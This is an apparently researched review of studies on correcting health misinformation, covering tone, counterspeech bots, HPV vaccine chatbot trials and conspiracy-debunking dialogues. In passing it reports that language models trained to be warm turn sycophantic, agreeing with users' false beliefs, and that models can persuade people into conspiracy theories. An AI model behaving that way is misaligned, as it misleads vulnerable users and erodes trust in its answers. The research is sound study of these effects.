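Among people who saw only the meme, belief that raw milk is more nutritious averaged 4.22 on a scale from 1 to 7. It averaged 3.11 after the neutral replies, 3.15 after the uncivil ones and 3.31 after the affirming ones. The second reply also explained that pasteurisation protects people from bacteria. Belief that raw milk is safe fell slightly, from 3.02 to about 2.75. Neither belief differed significantly between the three tones.

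That doesn't prove that tone has no effect, because each group had only about 150 people. If individual answers typically lay 1.5 points from their group's average, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between rude and neutral replies would run from about −0.3 to +0.4 points. Rudeness could have reduced the correction's benefit by a third without the experiment detecting it.

The insults were also fairly mild. Participants rated the uncivil replies 4.08 out of 7 for incivility, close to the middle of the scale. Few people have strong feelings about raw milk, and Bode and colleagues suggest that tone may matter more when a subject is emotional or partisan, as vaccines often are.

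Affirmation didn't help bystanders either, and participants did not rate the affirming replies as more civil than the neutral ones. Anik and colleagues' multi-agent framework requires every reply to open with empathy, but this experiment provides no evidence that such an opening makes bystanders more likely to believe the correction. It might still matter to the person who posted the claim, whom the experiment did not study.

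Bode and colleagues advise people to correct misinformation in whatever tone feels most comfortable. This is reasonable advice for someone who would otherwise say nothing, since a rude correction seems better than none. It makes less sense for a bot, which can write politely with no extra effort. Rudeness also had a drawback in the experiment, because people who saw the uncivil replies rated the original meme as less civil, although everyone saw the same meme.

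### Believing the correction and disliking its author

In a survey experiment, 873 Americans saw a news story on Facebook with comments that corrected misinformation in it. When the comments were uncivil, participants thought less of the comments and the people who had posted them, but they didn't change their opinion of the story's credibility.

Another experiment, with 416 people, compared comments that corrected an error in a news story with comments that reinforced it. Participants found civil comments more credible than uncivil ones, and corrections more credible than reinforcing comments. The two effects were separate, so participants still found uncivil corrections less credible than civil ones. The stories in these experiments dealt with American health-care policy and immigration, and neither experiment tested a medical claim.

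These findings are compatible with the raw milk result because they concern different outcomes. A reader can find a commenter unpleasant and still think the commenter is right. The replies about milk linked to the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration, so readers could accept the correction without trusting the commenter. An insult without evidence would probably persuade fewer people, because their opinion of the author would matter more. This is an inference, since none of these experiments varied both tone and evidence.

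A poor opinion of the corrector may matter more for a bot than for a person. Most people who argue under a post never meet the same readers again, but a bot answers thousands of posts under one name, so readers who dislike one of its replies may ignore the next.

Rudeness can also make a factual dispute feel like a political one. In the experiment with 873 people, uncivil corrections sometimes increased dislike of the opposing political side. The effect reversed when other users had given the comment an "angry" reaction, perhaps because readers took the reaction as disapproval of the rudeness. An insulting reply about vaccines could similarly come across as a partisan attack.

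### Replies to the person who posted

A person who posts a false claim has more at stake than a bystander because a correction contradicts them in public, and they may respond by defending themselves. Researchers have tested public replies on real social media users, but the experiments described here concern hate speech, toxic political comments or false political news, not health.

The largest test of machine-written replies took place on X in the summer of 2024. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, found 2,664 users who had posted hateful content and randomly assigned them to receive no reply or one of four kinds of reply. Two were generic messages that people had written in advance, and Meta's Llama 3 wrote the other two to suit each post. In each pair, one kind appealed to empathy for the people under attack and the other warned about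 consequences, such as damage to the user's reputation. The replies came from accounts that had ordinary names and looked as if they belonged to human users.

The researchers then followed the users for two weeks.

| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Average number of later hateful posts | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
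| Tailored empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Generic warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

The generic warning reduced later hateful posts by about one per user (p = 0.022) but did not detectably change how many users deleted the original post. Compared with no reply, a tailored empathetic reply made users about 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete it (p = 0.035). Users who received a tailored warning later published more hateful posts than those who received a generic one.

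This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The study compared four kinds of reply with no reply on three outcomes, making twelve comparisons. A strict correction for that many comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.004, and none of the reported effects has a p-value close to that threshold. The difference between tailored and generic warnings was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for which users paid for X Premium.

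The experiment also can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of using a model, because humans wrote the generic replies and a model wrote the tailored ones. Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognised the tailored text as a machine's and resented its attempt at empathy, but they did not ask the users. The results don't support the idea that confrontation was the problem, since the warnings were more confrontational than the appeals to empathy and the generic warning worked best.

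Research on Reddit produced a similar pattern. *The surprising ineffectiveness of countering hate speech on Reddit*, an article from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, reports that polite replies had little or no effect on whether people stayed active in hate groups. Hostile replies made them about 10% more likely to leave, though people who leave a group have not necessarily changed their minds. Burghardt, one of the researchers, still advises against hostility because it makes online discussion more toxic overall.

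Other tests have had better results with gentle or machine-written replies. In a field experiment on xenophobic posts, replies reduced later xenophobic messages. Expressions of disapproval had weaker effects than other approaches, though chance could explain the differences between them. In Poland, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues posted 753 machine-written replies beneath tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees (*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, 2023). Engagement with the tweets fell, by more than 20% for those with at least ten views. Engagement measures how other users respond to a tweet, not whether its author reconsiders.

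Tailoring may also work better in some forms than in others. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 ways of generating replies to toxic comments in Reddit's political groups. People rated replies as more persuasive when the model had seen the preceding conversation and the user's earlier comments. Several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse. The raters were paid crowd workers, though, and someone who receives a reply based on their old comments may find it intrusive.

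Even an accurate, well-meant correction can worsen what people share afterwards. *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment on 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. After the researchers publicly corrected them, the users retweeted lower-quality, more partisan and more toxic material. The tweets they wrote themselves did not change significantly.

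The researchers think that public correction shifts people's attention from accuracy to social concerns, such as how they look to others. The effect appeared in retweets but not in tweets that people had to compose, perhaps because a retweet takes only one click. Correction lowered the quality of what people shared next, but this doesn't imply that they believed the original story more strongly. Because the experiment compared correction with no correction, the harm may come from the public setting and not from any particular tone. Private conversations don't have that audience, and the next section includes a test in which a chatbot frames one as a debate.

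It is hard to know how much of this applies to health. Someone who posts a slur usually knows that many people disapprove, so a reminder of the consequences can restrain them without changing any belief. A parent who worries about a vaccine hasn't broken a social norm in this way, and a warning about their reputation could easily provoke reactance without giving them any reason to think the vaccine is safe. But being corrected in public is probably about as embarrassing on any subject, so the finding about retweets is the more worrying one for a health bot.

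### How models sound by default

In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) collected 1,498 fact-checks of COVID-19 misinformation from established fact-checking organisations, then had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral write articles about the same claims. They used software to score the style of both sets.

The models used less evidence and less forceful language than the professionals, and they appealed less often to authority, fairness and tradition. They also expressed slightly less certainty (a later section covers experiments on hedged and direct wording). The models' articles scored as harder to read on readability formulas.

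Readers still preferred the model's articles to those written by people. Zhou and colleagues showed 99 American adults five pairs of articles each, one by the model and one by a human, without revealing that a machine had written any of them. Readers found the model's article clearer in 62% of the comparisons, and found it more complete and more persuasive about as often. They liked its focus and its neutral, professional tone. They were more likely to find it persuasive when it appealed to authority less than the human article did, as reactance theory would predict.

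The disagreement about clarity is a reason for caution about relying on a readability formula, as Song and colleagues did. Such formulas don't measure how an article is organised, which readers also respond to.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the professionals. Zhou and colleagues used only human articles of 250 to 350 words, so that length would not reveal who wrote them, but the professionals' articles averaged 765 words. Readers never saw the longer explanations that fact-checkers usually write. They also judged which article seemed more persuasive, not whether either changed their beliefs.

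Models seem to do worse when they reply to a particular person. In *Debunking with Dialogue?*, Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević (2025) asked GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral to reply to 152 posts on X that promoted conspiracy theories. Half the posts were about supposed plots by "globalists" or a "deep state". The rest came from searches for terms such as "chemtrails", "bio-engineered" and "Big Pharma", so only some of the posts concern health.

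The replies were often superficial and repetitive. Llama 3 began 181 sentences with some variation on "It's important to". The researchers instructed the models to acknowledge fear where a post expressed it, but the models attributed fear to far too many posts. GPT-4o treated it as a main motive in 52% of its replies, Mistral in 31% and Llama 3 in 26%, while the human annotators saw it in fewer than 5% of the posts. A typical reply began by saying it was natural to feel concerned, then continued with "However". GPT-4o still did this after the researchers removed fear from the instructions as an example of an emotion.

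Some replies were patronising in a different way, dividing the world into right and wrong and presenting bodies such as the World Health Organization as infallible. Lisker and colleagues argue that this could alienate people who are inclined to believe conspiracy theories. The concern is reasonable, but the researchers themselves judged the replies and did not show them to such people.

Zhou and colleagues' readers may have liked the models' style partly because they saw so little of it. A stock opening that seems considerate in one reply looks automatic when it appears under fifty posts in the same thread. People who aren't frightened may also feel insulted when told that their fear is understandable. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so current ones may write differently. Anyone running a correction bot can check for stock phrases by reading a few hundred of its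 replies together, since they are hard to spot in a single reply.

### The price of warmth

Making a model warmer so that its replies don't sound cold or condescending can also make it more likely to agree with false claims. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations, making each one warmer while keeping its meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers and compared each model with its original version.

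The warmer models made more mistakes. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions and by 5.4 points on questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The average rise across all four sets of questions was 7.4 points.

The gap grew when users revealed a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that they thought it was London. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. Researchers call this tendency to go along with a user's beliefs sycophancy. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the three researchers work, gives a medical example. Most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack,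 but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether training itself had damaged the models. They trained three on cold, blunt versions of the same answers, and these were about as accurate as the originals or better. The warm models also did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one did worse on general knowledge. The warm models still had the knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation.

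The researchers' definition of warmth may be part of the explanation. Their warm style included empathy, informal language and "validating language". A model that learns to validate people's feelings may learn to validate their claims as well. The researchers suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but nobody yet knows how well that would work.

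The study's worst case, an upset person with a false belief, closely resembles a worried parent who blames a vaccine, so these results matter for health corrections. Most correction systems get their warm tone from instructions rather than special training. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested warm instructions and found smaller and less consistent losses than with training. But when users stated false beliefs, the instructions still cut one model's performance by as much as 14 percentage points.

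A dedicated correction bot has some protection, since it is told that the post is false and may be given evidence. Song and colleagues' model became much more polite in training without losing accuracy, so a model can clearly contradict someone politely. The risk is greater in private chat, where the model has to decide for itself whether the user is wrong.

Warmth may also affect how people treat a model's mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult general-knowledge questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot answered each question, either warmly or neutrally, and was wrong half the time. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

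People who used the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often, but not because warmth discouraged them from checking. Some people checked every answer and others checked none, depending mainly on their own attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots. Consulting another AI system predicted more accurate answers, but ordinary web search did not.

The questions were not about health, and people may be more careful about medical advice. Still, the two studies together suggest that a warm chatbot could be wrong more often and more convincing when it is wrong. No experiment described here has tested both effects with the same health corrections.

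### Help for human writers

A model can help people write their own replies instead of posting replies itself, so that each reply comes from a real person who can decide how it sounds. Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 550 people, reported in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*. Each participant answered two posts sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines, one based on statistics and the other on personal experience. The posts were adapted from a Reddit group that debates vaccines.

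Some participants wrote alone, while others had one of three forms of help from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. It offered set functions such as "Give me a hint" while they wrote, answered open-ended requests, or rewrote their finished draft. Afterwards, participants rated their own replies on scales from 1 to 7.

| Type of help | Effectiveness | Authentic tone | Authentic thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
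| None | 5.69 | 6.28 | 6.35 |
| Set functions while writing | 6.07 | 5.77 | 6.24 |
| Open-ended requests while writing | 5.98 | 5.83 | 5.91 |
| Rewriting a finished draft | 6.16 | 5.74 | 6.18 |

All three forms of help made people think their replies were more effective, but also made the replies sound less like them. Only people who made open-ended requests also felt that their replies reflected their thoughts less well. These comparisons leave out 31 people who had access to the model but never used it. That weakens the randomisation slightly, because the group that wrote alone had no equivalent people to remove.

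Li and colleagues hope that such tools will encourage more people to speak up, but their trial gives no direct evidence of this. Participants who rated their replies as more effective were more willing to post them, but people who had help from the model were no more willing to post than people who wrote alone.

The model mainly made replies longer, with more factual claims and more complex language than the drafts. Participants tended to think that such replies worked better, but readers might not agree, especially if they find complex text difficult. Li and colleagues point out that writers and audiences often disagree about how effective a message is, and their trial did not measure what readers believed before or after seeing the replies.

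Nearly 90% of the replies that people wrote alone relied on logic or statistics, even when the post told a personal story, and rewriting with the model kept that approach. Li and colleagues warn that answering someone's experience with numbers can seem dismissive even when the numbers are right. In such cases, the model may have helped people write a more thorough reply that the person who told the story still would not want to hear.

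## What happens when a chatbot argues against a false health belief?

Talking to a chatbot for a few minutes makes hesitant parents more willing to have a child vaccinated, but reading good government material works about as well. Chatbots have a clearer advantage over written facts when they argue against conspiracy theories, perhaps because a standard text rarely answers a believer's particular reasons. The evidence in a chatbot's replies seems to matter more than their friendliness.

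These conversations are private, and a person who isn't convinced can object and get an answer.

### A chatbot against a government web page

The most complete health test concerns the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes almost all cervical cancers. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to four groups. Every parent had a child aged 11 to 17 who was unvaccinated against HPV or whose vaccination status the parent didn't know. Before the trial, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100 on average.

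One group saw no message, and another read their own government's material about the vaccine for at least three minutes. The other two groups talked to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for at least three minutes. The researchers told the model to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating.

One of the two chatbots used the model's default style, while the other used a more conversational tone and kept each message to three sentences. According to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), the default chatbot wrote an average of 821 words per conversation and the conversational one wrote 373. The government texts were between 589 and 680 words long.

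The table compares each group with the parents who saw no message. The numbers are Cohen's d, with 95% confidence intervals for the immediate effects.

| Outcome | Government material | Default chatbot | Conversational chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention immediately afterwards | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49) |
| Intention after 15 days | 0.18 | No detectable effect | 0.11 |
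| Intention after 45 days | 0.17 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Reported vaccination within 45 days | No increase | No increase | No increase |

The government material initially raised intention by 13.5 points, and the effect was still 5.9 points after 45 days. At first, the default chatbot raised intention about as much as the material did, but the conversational chatbot raised it by about 5 points less.

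The conversational chatbot's small advantage at 15 days may be due to chance. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), covered only the 930 parents who passed stricter checks and found no effect from either chatbot at 15 days. The researchers had thought a natural, informal tone might be more engaging. But the conversational chatbot's short messages also carried less information, so the trial can't separate the effect of tone from that of saying less.

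Neither chatbot made these parents less willing to vaccinate on average, despite the parents' strong doubts. The 2014 MMR correction refuted a single myth, and intention to vaccinate fell among the parents with the least favourable attitudes. The HPV material and the chatbots made a general case for the vaccine, and the chatbots also addressed each parent's main objection. This approach may be safer, but the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

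The rise in intention did not lead to more vaccinations. Parents in the three groups that received information were no more likely than the others to report that their child had received the vaccine, or to click a link to book an appointment. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026) suggests that 45 days may have been too short, and that persuasion doesn't remove obstacles such as cost, lack of time and poor access to a doctor.

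### What the chatbot has to beat

A health agency already has a web page, so it needs to know whether a chatbot would do better. If the researchers had compared the chatbots only with no message, they could have truthfully reported that AI makes parents more willing to vaccinate, but that wouldn't have helped the agency much. Guntuku, the trial's senior researcher, told Penn Engineering, "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test."

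On the other hand, the trial may overstate how well the web page works. Parents had to spend three minutes with it, and many people would close it sooner at home. Parents spent about 70 seconds longer with the default chatbot than with the government text, so a chatbot may hold people's attention better, but a trial that makes everyone pay attention can't measure that advantage.

A chatbot can also look more effective than it is if people spend longer with it than with the material it is compared to. Sehgal and colleagues discuss an American trial in which a chatbot raised HPV vaccination intention by about 4 points more than a CDC brochure did. Parents had to look at the brochure for only one minute but talked to the chatbot for an average of twelve. The extra time could account for the whole difference.

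A larger trial found no clear difference between a chatbot and a CDC brochure. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports on 7,368 Americans who either had an unvaccinated child or did not yet have children. Compared with a conversation about something else, arguing with GPT-4 Turbo raised intention to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7. The brochure raised it by 8.0 points for sons and 5.5 for daughters. The published p-values imply that the chatbot's true advantage over the brochure is between about −1 and +5 points, so it could be modestly better.

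The chatbot in that trial was more likely than the brochure to raise a person's intention by more than 30 points. If other trials find the same, a chatbot might be worth offering to the minority it helps a lot. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and more people dropped out of the chatbot and brochure groups (12% and 14%) than the comparison group (5%).

AI-written messages sometimes persuade people more than official material does. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) studied 915 American adults who had never been tested for bowel cancer. A medical journal's summary for patients raised their intention to take a stool test by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, while a single message written by GPT-4.1 raised it by 12.9 points and a chatbot by 13.8. The model's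 texts were easier to read than the summary, and the researchers had the model tailor them to each person's age and gender. The AI did no better than the summary at raising intention to have a colonoscopy, a more invasive test.

The chatbot had no detectable advantage over the single AI message, although people spent three minutes longer with it. The trial was too small to show that the two were equally good, but sending a message is much easier than arranging a conversation. *Effects of a theory and evidence based motivational interviewing*, a Hong Kong trial that also measured trust in government, compared a chatbot with WhatsApp messages linking to government websites and found no significant difference in how vaccine hesitancy changed over time.

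### More appointments in China

A trial in China had a better result on what parents did. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,671 parents of girls at ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province. The researchers randomly assigned 90 school classes to the chatbot and 90 to usual care, which was any existing local promotion of the HPV vaccine.

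The chatbot used GPT-4 and retrieved information from a database that public health experts had checked. The database covered rumours about the vaccine as well as prices, clinics and how to make an appointment. Parents could use the chatbot whenever they liked for two weeks, and coordinators sent them the link every four days.

By the end of the two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had either vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. In the chatbot group, 75 had only booked and 17 had vaccinated their daughter, compared with 24 and 1 in the other group. The researchers checked vaccinations against official records but relied on parents' reports for appointments. The most popular version of the vaccine was in short supply, with waits of six months or more, so some bookings may not have led to a vaccination.

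In the Chinese trial, the chatbot had no detectable effect on willingness to vaccinate, which fell slightly in both groups. This is the reverse of the Western trial, where parents became more willing but did not vaccinate more. A plausible explanation is that the chatbot mainly had to help the Chinese parents act, since over 70% were already willing, while the Western parents first had to be persuaded. Almost half of the Chinese parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% in the other group.

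False beliefs changed only a little. Parents in the chatbot group judged an average of 2.7 of 4 statements about rumours correctly after the trial, up from 2.5, while the comparison group stayed at 2.4. Practical help probably mattered more than correcting rumours, though the trial did not test the two separately.

Unlike the comparison group, the chatbot group also received regular reminders. A text message every four days with a link to the booking page might alone have produced some of the same appointments. Parents in the chatbot group typically logged in only once or twice, and their median session lasted 2.9 minutes. In the Western trial, parents spent an average of about five minutes with the default chatbot. The two-week trial therefore probably didn't involve much more conversation, but it gave parents more time and more prompts to act.

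About 19% of the parents who agreed to take part dropped out or gave unusable answers, in similar proportions in the two groups. Families had to pay $48 to $183 a dose for the vaccine, and Hou and colleagues warn that their result may not apply where governments provide it free and schools give it routinely.

### When the outcome is belief

Chatbots have much larger effects in experiments that measure belief in a false claim and use an unrelated conversation as the control. In *Tailored Dialogues with Large Language Models to Counter Health Misconceptions*, Zhang, Cheung and Cheng asked 292 adults in Britain and the United States to choose a health misconception they held. Half then discussed it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for three rounds, while the rest talked to the model about the ethics of AI in education.

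Among people who discussed their misconception, agreement with it fell by 47% and confidence in it by 37%. The effects had a Cohen's d above 0.9, about twice the immediate effect of the default HPV chatbot. These results don't show that chatbots are better at correcting misconceptions than at promoting vaccines, because Zhang and colleagues had no group that read a fact sheet, and giving up a mistaken belief is easier than agreeing to have a child vaccinated.

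A 2024 study in *Science* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who built DebunkBot, made this kind of experiment well known. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A model summarised the theory in one statement, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. The model then argued against the theory, starting from the participant's own reasons, and the participant rated the statement again. Belief fell in both experiments, with effect sizes of 0.79 and 1.15, and most of the change remained two months later.

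These effects surprised many psychologists, because researchers had often assumed that conspiracy theories meet emotional or social needs that facts can't address. The 2024 experiments did not show whether the facts or something else about the conversation caused the effects.

### Which part of the conversation works?

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to answer this by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their two experiments involved 2,193 American adults who each believed a conspiracy theory. The table gives the average fall in belief in the first experiment, which had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4.

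| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points out of 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Model told to keep replies short | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Participants told the exchange was a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
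| Participants' own evidence left out of the statement they rated | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
| Belief rated before participants listed their evidence | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |
| Model told not to use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Each version tested a different explanation for why the conversations worked. If people trusted the chatbot because it seemed neutral, announcing its aim should have weakened the effect. If the conversations worked because they did not feel like a fight, calling them debates should have weakened it. The short replies, which cut the chatbot's output from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation, tested whether the amount of information was what persuaded people. None of these changes detectably reduced the effect.

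Belief fell by about as much when the researchers made the two changes to the ratings. The fall therefore isn't explained by people giving up one piece of evidence while still believing the theory, or by writing down their reasons temporarily altering their first rating.

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference, reducing the fall in belief from about 11 points to about 4. Part of that 4-point fall may not be due to the chatbot's arguments. In the second experiment, belief also fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to a model about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs.

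That experiment, which had 903 participants and used the newer GPT-5.2, also tested whether a full conversation was necessary. A conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message tailored to the person's theory lowered it by 11.8. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Being able to object and get an answer may help a little, but most of the benefit came from the first reply.

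The researchers told participants in the debate group that they were entering a debate, but they did not tell the model to behave any differently, and nobody in that group was deliberately insulted or mocked. The result suggests that people can accept correction in an exchange they expect to be adversarial. It does not show whether a rude or hostile chatbot would work equally well.

The experiment could also have missed fairly large effects. Most groups had about 130 people, so it could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7 points, more than half of the standard conversation's effect. The estimate for the debate version ranges from 3.6 points worse than the standard conversation to 4.9 points better, so calling the exchange a debate could have removed a third of the benefit without the researchers noticing.

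Removing the evidence also changed more than one thing. The model still told people that their theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and emotional appeals instead of evidence. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Some believers may have found this manipulative. The comparison shows that a correction with evidence works better than one with emotional appeals, but not which facts or sources matter most.

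Belief fell further when the model's first message relied more on evidence and credible sources, but not when it did more to build rapport. When the model was told to inform or to be brief, it built much less rapport than in the standard version but was not detectably less effective. This is encouraging for anyone running a correction bot, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. However, convincing-looking evidence can also support a falsehood, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can argue people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

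In the HPV trial, parents whose chatbot conversations contained the most evidence had lower intention to vaccinate. This does not necessarily contradict *Just the Facts*, because the chatbot may have offered more evidence to parents who raised more objections, and those parents were less likely to vaccinate in the first place. Sehgal and colleagues warn against interpreting this pattern as causal. Only the experiment on conspiracy theories deliberately varied how much evidence people received.

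### Why written facts sometimes fall behind

If chatbots persuade mainly through evidence, a good web page should be almost as effective, and in the HPV trials it was. But a static list of facts did much worse than a chatbot in two experiments on new conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports these experiments, which were run in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They compared a debunking conversation with a list of the known facts and with a conversation about something else.

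In the experiment about Trump, the debunking conversation lowered belief in the person's own theory by 5.6 points more than the list did and by 7.0 points more than the unrelated conversation did. In the experiment about Kirk, the differences were 6.5 and 7.5 points. The list therefore lowered belief by only about one point more than the unrelated conversation did, whereas the government material on HPV had an effect of more than 13 points on a scale of the same length.

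The most likely reason is that worries about a vaccine are easier to predict. Parents tend to ask about side effects, safety and whether their child really needs it, and a health agency can answer those questions on one page. Someone writing a list of facts about a shooting can't anticipate whether a reader blames the police, a foreign government or a political party. If so, a chatbot should help most with unusual or new health rumours that no leaflet covers yet. No trial described here has tested that prediction, and the HPV and conspiracy experiments also measured different outcomes.

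These experiments also show that a chatbot can weaken belief in conspiracy theories without decisive evidence. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on factual rebuttal and more on pointing out how little anyone knew, and belief still fell. A health chatbot would often have similarly little evidence early in an outbreak.

### The people who argued back

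Even when belief falls on average, some people can find the conversation infuriating. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, *Media and Communication*, 2026) describes participants' responses in the transcripts of the 2024 study. Some participants who were not persuaded simply said so, but others were angry. One wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses."

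Many of the complaints were about the chatbot itself. Participants called it naive, said it believed whatever officials told it, or assumed liberals had programmed it. Wardle and colleagues argue that people's ideas about what a chatbot is, and whose side it is on, affect whether they listen to it. Most experiments do not measure those ideas, so researchers may attribute to the arguments an effect that depends partly on trust in the chatbot.

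They also question whether a chatbot counts as a single treatment. In the 2024 study, one paragraph of instructions produced 1.4 million words of argument, and every participant had a different conversation. Without being told to, the model often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. A small change to the instructions might have produced quite different conversations.

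Their most serious worry is that arguing with a chatbot could strengthen the beliefs of people who resist it, or put them off chatbots in general, but they did not measure either effect. An angry message doesn't show that a person's belief grew stronger. To test that, researchers would have to check whether belief rises more often after a debunking conversation than after an unrelated one.

Later results suggest that trust in AI strengthens the effect of these conversations but isn't essential to it. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that the conversations worked better on people who trusted AI more. But even among people with fairly low trust, belief fell by 10.7 points compared with an unrelated conversation. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the arguments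 worked whether participants thought they came from a human or an AI.

*Just the Facts* also shows that the effect persists across several changes to the instructions and a change of model. Its evidence on resistance is less complete. Average belief fell even among the fifth of participants who had been most certain, so the conversations probably did not strengthen the belief in many people. A few could still have become more convinced. People were more likely to abandon the debunking conversation (5.1%) than the unrelated one (2.4%), and those who left may have been among the most irritated.

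The participants had volunteered for paid online studies, so they had some reason to stay and listen. A parent who asks a chatbot about a fever after a vaccination has not agreed to a debate and may be quicker to leave or take offence. Wardle and colleagues recommend interviewing people who resist and following up with them over time, which would be especially useful for health bots.

### Judging the next claim alone

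A chatbot that successfully corrects one false claim may not help people recognise the next. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this with 67 people over a month in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four headlines with pictures were real news or AI-generated fakes. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and finally judged new items without help.

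People judged news about 21 percentage points more accurately with the chatbot's help. But when they judged new items alone straight after the conversation, they did 15.3 points worse in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline occurred because they missed more fake news, while their accuracy on real news hardly changed.

It is less clear whether people had lost a skill. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, with an interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues think some of the decline after the conversations reflects tiredness or a short-lived reliance on the chatbot. The results show no sign that people learned to detect fakes, but they are weak evidence of lasting damage.

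Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so the study cannot show how they would have done without it. Boredom or harder later items might have affected their performance. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. Recognising an AI-generated news picture is also a different skill from judging a claim about a vaccine.

People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes at the start of sessions, while those whose chatbot gave away the answer immediately tended to be worse. These correlations come from a small group and are among many that the researchers examined. If the pattern is real, the direct, factual style that is best at correcting a belief may not be the best at teaching people to judge claims for themselves.

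The experiments on new conspiracy theories produced mixed evidence on whether the benefit extends to later events. When a second attempt on Trump's life followed two months after the first, people who had completed the debunking conversation were less likely than other participants to think that the truth about the new attempt would stay hidden (odds ratio 0.48). In the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues followed up 872 participants after a shooting at a church in Michigan. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about that attack, although it slightly lowered belief in conspiracy theories in general.

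## What happens when a correction sounds surer than the evidence allows?

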